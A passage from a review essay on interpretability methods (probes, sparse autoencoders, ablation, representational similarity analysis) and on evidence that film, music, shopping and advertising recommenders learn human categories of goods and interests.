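Only one viewing in ten is of a horror film, so always guessing "not horror" is 90% accurate. A probe given only the film's catalogue number reaches 96%, because the same films occur in the training and test viewings and it can memorise which of them are horror. A probe on the untrained network does nearly as well, because the network preserves which film the person watched. These results give no evidence that the recommender learned anything about horror.

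A better design would hold out whole films instead of individual viewings, so that the probe could not rely on a memorised list. The raw-input and untrained controls should then fall to about 90%. If the probe on the trained recommender still reached 96%, training must have given horror films something in common. Comparing with the raw input matters even more for games, where the input may include the player's own cards.

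### Directions that nobody chose in advance

With a probe, researchers can find only the categories they look for. A sparse autoencoder, such as the one Arviv and colleagues used, doesn't need a list of categories. It rebuilds a representation **x** from activations *z*ⱼ, most of them zero, as **x̂** = Σ *z*ⱼ**d**ⱼ plus a constant. Each direction **d**ⱼ, together with the rule for when it becomes active, is called a latent. Training minimises

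loss = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ Σ |*z*ⱼ|

The first term is the error in the reconstructed representation. The second penalises activity, so a larger λ leaves fewer latents active at once. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the few strongest activations. The loss contains nothing about human categories. Researchers hope that the units that give the sparsest description are also the model's meaningful ones.

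A language model usually labels the latents. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini read up to 15 texts that strongly activated a latent and wrote a short description, such as "sentiment terms". A second copy then read the description and 100 other texts, half of which activated the latent, and guessed which ones did. The latent's score is the share of correct guesses, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

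This procedure favours categories that already have names. A latent might represent films that people put on when they expect to fall asleep. Its strongest examples might be nature documentaries and slow dramas, and a language model would probably label it "slow-paced films". That label sounds right, but it would miss an action film that people put on at bedtime because they already know it well. The latent would get a middling score, so a researcher who reports only the best-labelled latents would leave it out. A list of well-labelled latents therefore can't show what share of a model's categories are human.

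The labels are also based on inputs that activate a latent, so they don't show which relevant inputs fail to activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts resembling each latent's examples. Among 1,347 latents with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 of those to a fifth or fewer. Human judges found 79% of the texts that failed to activate a latent indistinguishable from its real examples, so poor texts don't explain most of the failures. Most latents did better, but a direction labelled "horror" could still fail to activate on many horror films. One known cause is that a general latent, such as "maths", doesn't activate when a more specific one, such as "algebra", does.

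Average label scores can also mislead when they count every latent equally. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, found that the latents contributing most to the total activation are systematically harder to interpret than the rest, so such an average makes the autoencoder look easier to understand than it is.

### Does the autoencoder find the model's own units?

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared autoencoders of eight sizes, from 768 to 98,304 latents, all trained on the same layer of the language model GPT-2. The larger autoencoders kept adding latents for things the smaller ones had missed, such as the phrase "make sure", and merged latents that had been separate. This suggests that the model has no one true set of units, because a large enough autoencoder should find such a set, and further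 growth should then change little.

The merging happens because training penalises active latents. To describe coloured shapes, a small autoencoder might have three latents for colours and three for shapes, so it uses two to describe a blue square. An autoencoder with nine latents can have one for each combination of colour and shape, so it uses only one. This description is sparser but contains no new information.

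Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first to separate such combinations into parts. The second autoencoder represented 49,152 latents using 2,304 more basic ones, about four for each, and accounted for 55% of the variance in their directions. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with E.

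Whether a study of films finds "horror", "slasher film" or "1980s slasher film" depends partly on how many latents the researcher gave the autoencoder. This makes it hard to tell from an autoencoder whether a model has anything like Rosch's basic level.

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether autoencoders recover the true directions in artificial representations, each made by adding together about 20 directions from a known set of 3,200. When some directions were much more common than others, as is usual in real models, all four types of autoencoder they tried accounted for 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. So if an autoencoder has no latent for a rare human category, the model may still represent that category.

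They also trained autoencoders on a real language model, Gemma-2-2B, while restricting what they could learn. In one version, each direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of a random starting point. These restricted autoencoders had an average label score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. On a test of how well single latents pick out concepts such as sentiment, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.69 and the ordinary ones 0.72.

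An angle of 37 degrees still leaves the latents considerable room to learn. When Korznikov and colleagues instead froze the random rules for when each latent becomes active, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7. The summary people sometimes give of this result, that random latents are just as interpretable, is therefore too strong. But the result undermines the usual inference that a latent with a high label score is a unit of the model. With 73,728 latents, some will match almost any familiar concept by luck. Studies should therefore report how a restricted or random version scores on the same test. Researchers can run this check on user embeddings too.

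### Changing the representation

To find out whether a model uses a category, researchers intervene, which means changing a representation on purpose and observing the predictions. In ablation they remove a direction. If **ŵ** is a direction of length 1, the new representation is

**h**′ = **h** − (**h** · **ŵ**)**ŵ**

In steering, researchers instead strengthen the direction by adding a multiple of **ŵ**. Alfasi and colleagues did something similar when they changed the mix of men's and women's clothes in a recommender's output.

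Finding the right categories in a model is a poor substitute for testing whether they affect its answers. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the latents active when a language model answered a question directly with those active after it had written out its reasoning. The overlap was generally high. But when the overlap was above the median, the effect of ablating the shared latents was only 8% more likely than usual to be above its own median. Ablating the shared latents typically lowered the probability of the answer, while ablating the same number of randomly chosen latents hardly changed it. Any ablation study needs a random comparison like this, because deleting part of a representation can do damage whatever that part stands for.

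If the researcher removes the horror direction and the recommendations stay the same, the recommender may still use horror. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a simple example in which a model stores a yes-or-no fact *y* twice, as **h** = (*y*, *y*). A probe happens to read the first copy, so the researcher deletes that copy, leaving (0, *y*). The old probe fails, but a new one can read *y* from the second copy. If the rest of the model also reads the second copy, its predictions won't change, even though they depend entirely on *y*.

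Jiang found the same pattern in trained networks. In one that tracked whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones, probe accuracy was 0.987 before the ablation and 0.988 with a new probe trained after it. In another that tracked how deeply brackets were nested, the new probe was still perfect, but the ablation had reduced the network's accuracy on the task by almost a third. So a large effect doesn't prove that the model needs the information either. It may only show that later layers read the information from one particular place.

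A more thorough test keeps deleting directions until no new linear probe does better than chance. In two networks adapted from pretrained language models, this removed 71% and 89% of their relative accuracy, whereas deleting the same number of random directions removed less than 3%. The networks therefore relied for most of their performance on representations that had looked unimportant under the simpler test.

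The researcher with the film recommender should therefore train a new probe after the ablation. If the new probe can still detect horror, the experiment hasn't tested whether the model uses the category. If it can't, and the recommendations still haven't changed, she has good evidence that the model doesn't use the category. Even then, the category might remain in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

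Failed steering is harder to interpret. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same latent in many contexts and measured how the language model's output changed. Few latents had a consistent effect. The effect of a latent that helps the model copy an earlier word, for example, varies because the word is different in each text. The effect of a bluffing representation could also vary, because a player who suspects a bluff should usually call with a decent hand but may still fold a hopeless one. Adding that representation in every situation and averaging the results could make an important category look useless.

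Steering can also succeed when the direction doesn't match the human category exactly. If the horror direction partly marks young viewers, strengthening it will make the model predict more horror viewing, but also more of everything else young people watch. A careful study therefore checks that the model's other outputs stay the same. In Korznikov and colleagues' editing test, for instance, the edited model should place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. Their restricted autoencoders did as well on this test as ordinary ones (0.73 against 0.72), so even an edit that changes only its target doesn't prove that the researcher has found the model's own units.

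### Comparing two tables of distances

To compare the shape of categories, researchers have to relate a person's judgements to a list of numbers in a model, but the individual judgements and numbers don't correspond to each other. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares distances instead. If people find two films similar, the model's representations of them should be close together. *Representational geometry* notes that this removes the need to match up the parts of the two systems.

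Suppose people rate how different four films are from one another, from 0 for "the same kind of film" to 10 for "completely different". The first table shows invented ratings.

| People | *The Exorcist* | *Airplane!* | *Toy Story* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Halloween* | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| *The Exorcist* | | 8 | 10 |
| *Airplane!* | | | 4 |

The second has the distances between a model's representations of the same films, also invented.

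| Model | *The Exorcist* | *Airplane!* | *Toy Story* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Halloween* | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| *The Exorcist* | | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| *Airplane!* | | | 0.5 |

The two scales differ, so we compare ranks. Each table ranks the six pairs of films from most to least similar. Both put *Halloween* and *The Exorcist* first and *The Exorcist* and *Airplane!* fourth. The other four pairs are each one place out, so the squared differences in rank add up to 4. Spearman's rank correlation for *n* pairs is

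ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 4) / (6 × 35) ≈ 0.89

A strong correlation can be a coincidence. Suppose a model represents only a film's year of release: 1973 for *The Exorcist*, 1978 for *Halloween*, 1980 for *Airplane!* and 1995 for *Toy Story*. If we use the number of years between films as the distance, the correlation with people's ratings is still 0.71, because the two horror films happen to be close in date and the film least like them came much later. If we added *Scream*, a horror film from 1996, and people placed it near the other two horror films and far from *Toy Story*, the correlation would fall to about zero.

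Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2023), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, produced the same effect in real networks. They trained one network to classify ordinary photographs into ten categories. For another, they added a pixel to each photograph. The pixel's position indicated the category, and they chose the positions so that similar categories had nearby pixels. The second network learned to rely on the pixel and did little better than chance without it. But on photographs with the pixel, its RSA score with the first network was almost as high as the score between two normally trained networks. Another network, which relied on a small patch instead of a pixel, matched recordings from monkeys' visual cortex as well as a normally trained network did.

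Dujmović and colleagues chose the positions to make this happen, but similar coincidences occur without planning, because items from one broad category tend to share many properties. Horror films, for example, are meant to frighten, but they also tend to have similar audiences, budgets, posters and release dates. A recommender could reproduce people's table from any of these properties.

The inputs can also raise the score. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, used a method closely related to RSA to compare the first layers of image networks. Two networks with random weights scored 0.99, while a trained network and an adapted version of it scored only 0.95. Similar pictures produce similar activity even in a random network. When Cui and colleagues subtracted the part of each table that they could predict from the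 similarity of the pictures, the random pair's score fell to 0.43 and the trained pair's to 0.72. The same subtraction would help with recommenders. If films that share viewers are already close together in the raw log, a match with people's ratings may have little to do with what the model learned.

Low scores can be misleading too. If a model used a hundred numbers for "animated" and one for "frightening", the table would mostly reflect whether films were animated, even if the model relied on both features equally. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues that networks which compute the same thing can have very different tables if they hold different numbers of copies of each feature. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), two networks that computed the same complicated function looked less similar to each other than to a network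 that computed a simpler one.

Some researchers deal with this by first adjusting the model's representations to fit human judgements. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) found that image networks with clearly different tables became much more alike after this adjustment. When one of the networks had generated the choices, it wasn't always the one that fitted them best. A match found after adjustment is therefore partly a result of the adjustment.

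A single score also doesn't show where a model matches people. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* reports a correlation of 0.55 between people and an image network. That could mean a rough match on all properties, or a close match on some and none on others. The paper had to compare individual dimensions to find out which.

### What to measure in people

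RSA needs human judgements of similarity, which are expensive to collect. Four films make six pairs, but the 1,854 objects in THINGS, a widely used set of images, make more than 1.7 million. Ratings are also hard to keep consistent, since two people who find a pair equally similar may rate it 5 and 7.

Odd-one-out choices avoid the second problem. A participant sees three items and picks the one that fits least well. Picking *Toy Story* from a set with *Halloween* and *The Exorcist* implies that the other two are the most similar pair. To get a model's answer, the researcher finds which two of the model's three item representations are closest and takes the remaining item. However, the choice depends on which other items are in the set. *Airplane!* is probably closer to *Paddington* when the third film is *Scream*, because both are comedies, but it may be the odd one out when the third film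 is *Toy Story*, because it isn't for children.

Typicality ratings test the inner structure of a single category more directly. People rate how good an example of horror each film is, and the researcher correlates their average ratings with how strongly each film activates the model's horror direction. The most useful films are borderline cases and films whose audience is unusual for their genre. A study that used only obvious examples could find a near-perfect match even if the model's category and the human one had quite different boundaries.

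A model can agree with people about single items without agreeing about how those items relate to each other. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) compared people's and language models' judgements of sentences. The models' ratings agreed fairly well with people's, but RSA, which compares patterns of similarity between items, gave much lower correlations, well short of the agreement between people.

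The agreement between people also limits how high a model can score. A model gives the same answer whoever the participant is, so if participants differ, no model can agree perfectly with all of them. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) estimates this limit with a common measure called the noise ceiling. For the upper bound, researchers correlate each person's table with the average of everyone's tables, including that person's own. For the lower bound, they leave that person out of the average. If the bounds are 0.70 and 0.60, a model that scores 0.58 predicts an individual's judgements almost as well as the average of other people does. If the bounds were 0.95 and 0.93, a model with the same score would predict them much less well than that average does.

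Treating disagreement as noise can hide real differences between groups, though. Rosch found that the level people treat as basic depends on how much they know, and horror fans may well draw distinctions that other viewers don't. The average of the two groups' judgements might not describe anyone's category. A recommender trained mostly on fans' viewing could match the fans closely but score below the ceiling for the general public, so the people in the test should resemble the people in the training data.

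## Do advertising and recommendation models learn human categories of goods and interests?

Several research teams have looked for film genres and product types inside recommenders, and a few have changed a representation to see whether the recommendations change. Hardly anyone has asked viewers or shoppers how typical an item is of its category. We therefore know more about whether these categories can be decoded from recommenders and affect recommendations than about whether they are structured like people's categories.

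### From scores to audiences

Many large recommenders have two parts, which engineers call towers. One turns what the system knows about a user into an embedding **e**ᵤ, and the other turns an item into an embedding **e**ᵢ. A function *g* then combines the two into a score:

ŷ(*u*, *i*) = *g*(**e**ᵤ, **e**ᵢ)

Arviv and colleagues studied two MovieLens recommenders. The simpler one multiplies the user's and item's lists entry by entry and adds up the products, while the other passes both lists through a small neural network. With either recommender, a company can compute the item embeddings in advance and reuse them for every user.

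Advertisers also compare users with each other. In lookalike modelling, an advertiser supplies a list of existing customers, and the system searches for other people whose embeddings are close to theirs. *Async Learned User Embeddings for Ads Delivery Optimization* (2024) describes a related method, in which an advertisement that one person clicked becomes a candidate to show to similar people. If that person then buys a T-shirt, the system can also show the similar people shoes from the same company. Nobody has to know what these people have in common, and Kozaczuk and colleagues point out that lookalike methods don't reveal it.

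The individual numbers in a user embedding rarely stand for one interest each. Dervishaj, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025), in *Are Representation Disentanglement and Interpretability Linked in Recommendation Models?*, sorted the MovieLens tags into 20 clusters and assigned users to a cluster if at least half of their films belonged to it. They scored how far each number in the embedding helped to predict just one cluster, on a scale from 0 to 1. Four recommenders scored between 0.16 and 0.19, including two designed to separate interests. An earlier study had reported 0.75 for one of those two, but Dervishaj and colleagues could not reproduce that result. If human categories are present, they are more likely to be directions that combine many of the numbers, which sparse autoencoders are designed to find.

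### Genres, eras and popularity

An ordinary sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild embeddings accurately, but a small error in an embedding can still change which films come out on top. Arviv and colleagues therefore added a second term to the training loss:

*L*(prediction) = average of (ŷ(*u*, *i*) − ỹ(*u*, *i*))²

Here ỹ is the recommender's score when it uses the rebuilt embeddings, and the average is over a random sample of users and items. The recommender stays fixed. Without this term, the rebuilt embeddings produced quite different recommendations, but when the term had too much weight, more latents were active at once and each latent's top items had less in common.

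Besides the two film recommenders, they trained two on Last.FM, a record of which artists people listened to. For each latent that seemed to match a category, they calculated its purity, the share of its top items that have the matching tag. The table shows some of their results for the top fifty items.

| Category | Simpler recommender | Neural recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Horror | 1.00 | 0.96 |
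| Science fiction | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Comedy | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Drama | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| Children's | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Crime | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Action | 0.60 | No latent found |
| 1990s action | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Metal (music) | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Country (music) | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Reggae (music) | 0.60 | No latent found |

Both film recommenders have a clear horror latent and a clear children's latent, but they differ on action films. The simpler recommender has a latent for action films in general and a much purer one for action films of the 1990s. The neural recommender has no general action latent, but its latent for 1990s action films is very pure. This partly supports the natural abstraction hypothesis, since two designs trained on the same log share some categories but not others. The difference may also come from the autoencoders, which had only 22 latents each for films and so had little room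 for overlapping categories.

A high purity score is less informative when the genre is common. In the larger MovieLens set that Klenitskiy and colleagues used, dramas account for 47% of the recorded viewings and horror films for less than 7%, so a drama latent with a purity of 0.65 is not far above random selection, while a horror latent with a purity of 0.96 is far above it. Purity also doesn't account for the films in a genre that a latent misses. Klenitskiy's team measured this in their own recommender and found that the best horror latent was active on 89% of horror viewings, but the best drama latent was active on only 37% of drama viewings and the best crime latent on 34% of crime viewings.

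The latent for popular films has little to do with content. Its top fifty films in the simpler recommender are, on average, in the most popular 6% of the catalogue. The neural recommender and both music recommenders have a similar latent. In *Opening the Black Box*, Ahmadov and Mansoury (2025) adjusted such latents to make a recommender favour popular items less. Kozaczuk and colleagues found latents that track how much a person watches, regardless of which films, and renamed them so that they would not be mistaken for tastes.

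### Categories narrower than a genre

With 2,048 latents instead of 22, Klenitskiy and colleagues found much narrower groupings. One latent responds to Japanese anime but hardly at all to other animation. Another responds to the *Star Wars* series, and further latents respond only to *Episode I* or only to *Episode IV*. Others respond to films that aren't in English, films of the 1980s, and films released around 2004 and 2005. People don't usually think of films from 2004 and 2005 as a category, so that latent may instead reflect when a group of users was active on MovieLens and rating new films.

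In *From Knots to Knobs*, Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026) compared latents with tags written by MovieLens users. These tags are closer to viewers' own categories than the catalogue's genres are. They measured how distinctive a set of latents each tag's films activated. In three versions of the experiment, the most distinctive tags were mostly names, such as Quentin Tarantino, James Bond, Studio Ghibli and the Coen brothers. The least distinctive were "boring" and "BD-R", a type of disc.

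People use "boring" as a category, but a recommender may have trouble learning it. Viewers disagree about which films are boring, and Spišák and colleagues kept only ratings of four stars or more, so most films that bored a viewer would be missing from that viewer's record. Many recommenders learn only from what people chose or liked, so we should expect them to learn categories that explain people's choices more easily than categories that explain their regrets.

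The results are less clear for clothes than for films. Alfasi and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 50 latents on their Amazon fashion recommender and had Claude Opus 4.5 name each latent from its top products. Claude could label most of the first 22 latents only as "Clothing, Shoes & Jewelry", Amazon's name for the whole department. It gave later latents more specific labels, such as women's clothing or types of footwear.

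That progression from broad to narrow may come from the training method rather than from levels of category like Rosch's in the recommender. The researchers trained the autoencoder so that its first few latents had to rebuild each embedding without the others, which pushes broad directions to the front. When Arviv and colleagues used the same technique, it made little difference for films, but for music the early latents corresponded to large audiences and the later ones to small genres such as Nordic melodic death metal.

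### Shoppers as mixtures of interests

A category of goods is not yet an interest. Kozaczuk and colleagues connect the two by deriving their weighted sum of behavioural modes from a simple model of how people shop. Let *p*ₖ(*z*) be the probability that someone acting purely in mode *k* makes purchase *z*. A shopper with weights *w*ₖ, which add up to 1, then makes purchase *z* with probability

*p*(*z*) = Σ *w*ₖ *p*ₖ(*z*)

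Each purchase comes from one mode and doesn't depend on the others. Now let *f*(*z*) be the embedding of a purchase, and let the shopper's embedding **u** be the average of *f*(*z*) over everything she bought. The expected value of an average is the expected value for a single purchase, so

E[**u**] = Σ *p*(*z*) *f*(*z*), summed over purchases

Substituting the first formula and collecting the terms for each mode gives

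E[**u**] = Σ *w*ₖ **d**ₖ, where **d**ₖ = Σ *p*ₖ(*z*) *f*(*z*)

Suppose each embedding has two numbers, and dog lovers' purchases average (0.9, 0.1) while new parents' purchases average (0.2, 0.8). A shopper who is 0.7 dog lover and 0.3 new parent should have an embedding near (0.69, 0.31). A real shopper's embedding will differ slightly from this because she makes a limited number of purchases.

The result is exact only for embeddings that are averages. For a transformer, it holds approximately if the model's internal activity is a sum of directions and those directions respond in proportion to the mixture. The assumption that modes add up is also doubtful in some cases. For example, a new parent who owns a dog may buy a gate to keep the dog away from the baby, which neither a typical dog lover nor a typical new parent would need.

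More importantly, the derivation doesn't require the modes to be human categories. One could split "dog lovers" into those who shop early in the month and those who shop late, and the algebra would still work. The derivation explains how an embedding could store a person's interests if her behaviour is a mixture of them, but experiments are needed to test whether people would recognise the parts of that mixture.

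### Recovering categories that researchers put in

Kozaczuk and colleagues ran two versions of their test on invented shoppers. In both, Claude Opus 4.6 generated the 75 modes, each with a description and example products. Each shopper had two to six modes, and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the purchase histories, in which 5–20% of orders were unrelated to the shopper's modes.

In the first version, a text model turned each product name into an embedding, and the shopper's embedding was the average of these. The autoencoder recovered about 80% of the modes even with each embedding compressed to 16 numbers, and all of them when the embeddings were large enough. But a text model already gives "dog lead" and "dog bowl" similar embeddings without any shopping data, so this version can't show that shopping behaviour is enough to produce the category.

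The second version, which recovered 73 of the 75 modes, removes that problem because a transformer learned from the histories with each product represented as an arbitrary item. Two older methods, independent component analysis and *k*-means clustering, recovered only 59% and 52% of the modes from the same embeddings. But a language model generated the histories from 75 descriptions in ordinary English, so human categories shaped the data, probably more neatly than they shape real shopping.

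The researchers also ran one of the checks that Korznikov and colleagues proposed, an autoencoder whose directions must stay close to random starting points. It performed about as well as the ordinary autoencoder only when there were many more latents than numbers in the embedding, and it did worse as the embeddings grew. This suggests that the ordinary autoencoder was finding structure in the embeddings and not just benefiting from a large choice of directions. The researchers skipped the check for real shoppers and viewers because they used four latents per number there and considered it unnecessary at that ratio. Their reasoning is plausible, but it depends on the invented shoppers resembling the real ones.

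### Finding real audiences by name

If a latent labelled "new parents" really tracks new parents, it should be possible to use it to find them. Kozaczuk and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 name each latent by comparing ten people who strongly activated it with ten who didn't. A second language model then chose the latents whose names were relevant to a request such as "new parents", and the system ranked everyone by how strongly they activated those latents.

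Success was measured by lift, which is the share of correct people near the top of the ranking divided by their share in the whole group. A lift of 1 is no better than chance. In the shopping data, six tasks used purchases before 2021 to find people who would later buy goods such as pet supplies or gardening products. Two more tasks were to find people who had said in a survey that they had a baby or moved house in 2021. The film data had 32 requests, such as "Fans of Quentin Tarantino films".

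| Average lift | Sparse autoencoder | Independent components | *k*-means | Text comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later purchases | 1.93 | 1.86 | 1.85 | 1.39 |
| Life events | 5.30 | 4.75 | 4.29 | 2.13 |
| Film audiences | 2.53 | 1.99 | 2.16 | 1.64 |

The text comparison uses no latents. It compares the request directly with the names of the films or product categories in a person's history.

The life events are the most convincing part because the researchers checked them against what people said, not against more purchases. A nursery worker and a new father may both buy nappies, but only the father would report a birth. However, the input already contained human product categories, so the system learned which categories new parents buy together, not the categories themselves.

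The film result is better evidence about the recommender than about the autoencoder, whose lead over *k*-means was not statistically significant. In a second recommender, *k*-means was very slightly ahead (2.41 against 2.38). So two quite different ways of dividing the same embeddings both produced groups that a language model could name and use. The embeddings must contain information about these audiences, but the test can't show which division, if either, the recommender relies on.

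The test also assigns users to audiences imprecisely. A user counts as part of an audience if she has rated at least three films whose titles match a list. The samurai list includes Akira Kurosawa's *Ran*, and the rule accepts those letters anywhere in a title, so *Dr. Strangelove* and *Young Frankenstein* match too. That may be why the test counts 1,724 of 6,040 users as fans of Japanese samurai cinema, but only 47 as fans of the French New Wave. Errors like this affect every method tested, so they probably don't explain the autoencoder's advantage over the text comparison.

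### Do the recommendations depend on these categories?

Several teams have altered embeddings as well as reading information from them. Klenitskiy and colleagues took latents for action, children's films, fantasy, science fiction and Westerns, set one at a time to a chosen value, and produced a new top ten for every test user. As they raised each latent, its genre's share of the recommendations rose steadily from almost nothing to a large majority.

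The side effects also made sense. Strengthening the fantasy latent brought in more adventure films, and strengthening the children's latent pushed out dramas, thrillers and crime films. Strengthening the Western latent increased only Westerns. One user's list was mainly action films and thrillers. Turning the science fiction latent up very high made every film on the list science fiction, but many were still action films or thrillers as well. Smaller changes mostly reduced accuracy by less than 10%, so the recommender still worked.

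For comparison, the researchers trained linear probes with the genre tags. The probes' directions had an average correlation of 0.70 with the tags, compared with 0.44 for the best latents, but the directions and the latents were about equally good at changing the recommendations. Evidently, the recommender does not always depend more on a direction that matches the tags more closely.

Spišák and colleagues found a sharper contrast between reading a category and changing it. They mixed a user's latents with the one they wanted to promote:

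new latents = (1 − α) × old latents + α × chosen latent

The original latents are scaled to add up to 1, and α sets the strength of the promotion. Promoting a tag's latent worked well in ELSA, a fairly simple recommender. For a user who liked classic Hollywood films and musicals, promoting "love story" brought up *Titanic*, but also *Casablanca* and *The Sound of Music*. In MultVAE, a more complicated recommender, promoting the latent most representative of a tag failed completely, even though tags activated fewer latents than in ELSA. The same latent was often the most representative of many tags. Choosing the latent most distinctive to each tag helped somewhat, so the failure may come partly from how the researchers matched tags to latents, and it doesn't prove that MultVAE failed to learn these categories.

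The effect in fashion was tiny. Women's products initially made up 53% of the recommendations. When Alfasi and colleagues strengthened six latents for women's fashion by 50%, the share rose to 54%, and when they halved them, it fell to 52%. They tested only 50 users and did not report the effect of changing six random latents, so this is weak evidence that the recommender uses the category.

Editing an item's embedding can override its category. Arviv and colleagues increased one latent in Bob Dylan's embedding, and he began to appear in the top thirty recommendations for people who mainly listened to metal, electronic music or contemporary pop. The recommender clearly uses that latent, but the edit did not change Dylan's genre. A company could use the same method to promote any product to people with no interest in it.

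All these studies add an autoencoder to a finished recommender, so the latents may not be the recommender's own units. Vančura and Alves (2026), in *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations from Interactions*, avoided this problem by training a version of ELSA with sparse embeddings from the start. They could make the embeddings ten times smaller without losing accuracy, and the active dimensions sorted items into segments that people could interpret. This recommender computes its scores directly from the segments. People still have to judge whether a segment is a category they would use themselves.

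### The labels come from somewhere else

In most of these studies a language model supplies the labels, which favours categories that already have names. For the film labels of Kozaczuk and colleagues, a language model first summarised each person's viewing under set headings, including era, genre and favourite directors or franchises, and the labels then came from those summaries. This procedure makes a label such as "1990s B-movie action-thriller" almost inevitable.

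The labelling model also scored its confidence in each label, and the researchers dropped latents whose labels scored below 0.6 before searching for audiences. This removed about a third of the film latents and 7% of the active shopping latents. The researchers suspect that the discarded latents are finer categories that the model would have recognised with more information about the films. This is possible but untested, and some of the discarded latents may have no human equivalent.

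Filtering out the low-confidence latents made little difference to the film results, so the filter doesn't explain the successful searches. But the broader claim that user embeddings are sums of interpretable modes has direct support for only about two-thirds of the film latents. The confidence scores also depend on which model assigns them. When Llama 3.3 relabelled the shopping latents, it gave nearly every one a confidence of about 0.92, so the filter removed nothing.

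A language model can give a latent a sensible label even when the recommender does not place the latent's top products close together. One of the women's fashion latents that Alfasi and colleagues studied received a consistent label because its top products were all women's clothes, but those products were scattered widely across the recommender's embeddings.

Human judges have checked labels in at least one case. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Internal Representations of Recommendation Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, named latents from three types of recommender, and human experts gave the labels an average relevance of 3.89 out of 4. This supports the labels' accuracy, but the experts did not have to produce the groups themselves, which is harder than agreeing that "romantic comedies" describes a list of films. A stronger test would ask people to sort a mixture of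 films without any labels, then compare their groups with the latents.

### Films and clothes already come in categories

If the labels are right and a recommender does have a horror category, it may have learned it partly from how films are made and sold, as well as from viewers' tastes. Studios set out to make horror films, advertise them to people who liked earlier ones, and release them around Halloween. Shops and streaming services then display them together. The human category therefore influences which films exist and which ones a viewer sees before she chooses, so it affects the log of her choices even if she doesn't think in terms of genre.

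A system's predictions can shape the data that later systems learn from. *Against Opacity* (2025) notes that if an advertising platform predicts few clicks for an advertisement, it may charge more and show it less, which helps the prediction come true. Recommenders have a similar feedback loop. If an old system showed horror films mainly to horror fans, a new system trained on the resulting log will partly learn the old system's groupings.

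The recommenders still learned a human category from behaviour, without being given the tags. But the people who made and sold the goods had already organised that behaviour around the categories, so the finding is weaker evidence that any good predictor of people would arrive at our categories. The same objection applies to the shopping categories, since shops put baby products together.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by showing people randomly chosen films without posters, genres or recommendations, and training a model only on which ones they finished. If a horror latent still appeared, it would have to come from viewers' reactions to the films. Researchers could also look for categories that audiences use but the industry doesn't, such as films people put on to fall asleep. The latents for popularity and heavy viewing at least show that recommenders learn some patterns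 that aren't in the studios' marketing.

### Models that predict clicks on advertisements

Nobody appears to have published a study that applies these methods to a model trained to predict clicks on advertisements. The evidence on advertising is therefore indirect, coming from film, music and shopping data, and from audience searches like those of Kozaczuk and colleagues, which resemble what advertisers do but involve no advertisements.

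The closest work builds separate interests into the model's design. *Disentangled Interest Network for Out-of-Distribution CTR Prediction* (2026) describes a click-prediction model with several encoders, each of which uses only a few facts about the user and the item. One encoder might represent an interest in content, based on a product's category and picture, and another an economic interest, based on its price and brand. Because the designers decided in advance that the model would have separate interests of this kind, finding them would be only weak evidence that models learn them on their own. *Against Opacity* uses language models to explain predicted click rates to advertisers, but does not look for categories in the embeddings.

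Click-prediction models would also be a harder case than the MovieLens recommenders. Their input often includes a product's category, brand and price, so human categories are present before training begins. A researcher who found a "luxury goods" latent in one would first need to show that it contained information beyond the price and brand fields.

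## Do advertising models represent the person's traits and feelings?

A latent for luxury goods would describe what someone buys, but an advertiser would also like to know whether she is rich. Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, estimated the incomes of 2,623 Americans from their Facebook Likes and status updates. The estimates correlated with people's incomes at up to 0.43 and added information beyond social and demographic facts about each person. Records of behaviour therefore contain information about people as well as goods. It is harder to show that a model trained on such records sorts people by income, personality, gender or mood.

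### Personality from Facebook Likes

The best-known study of this kind is an older one, *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* by Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), which used data from over 58,000 Facebook users. Their table had a row for each user, a column for each of about 55,000 things people could Like, and a 1 wherever a user had Liked something. They reduced it to 100 components by singular value decomposition, as described in *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability*, which gives every user and every Like a list of 100 numbers. Combining a user's list with a Like's list, as the simpler MovieLens recommender does with its lists, gives a score as close as possible to the entry in the table, so a user's 100 numbers are in effect an embedding.

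The researchers then fitted a regression to predict each trait from these numbers. Given two people, one from each group, the regressions correctly distinguished gay from straight men 88% of the time, African Americans from white Americans 95% of the time, and Democrats from Republicans 85% of the time. Guessing would be right half the time.

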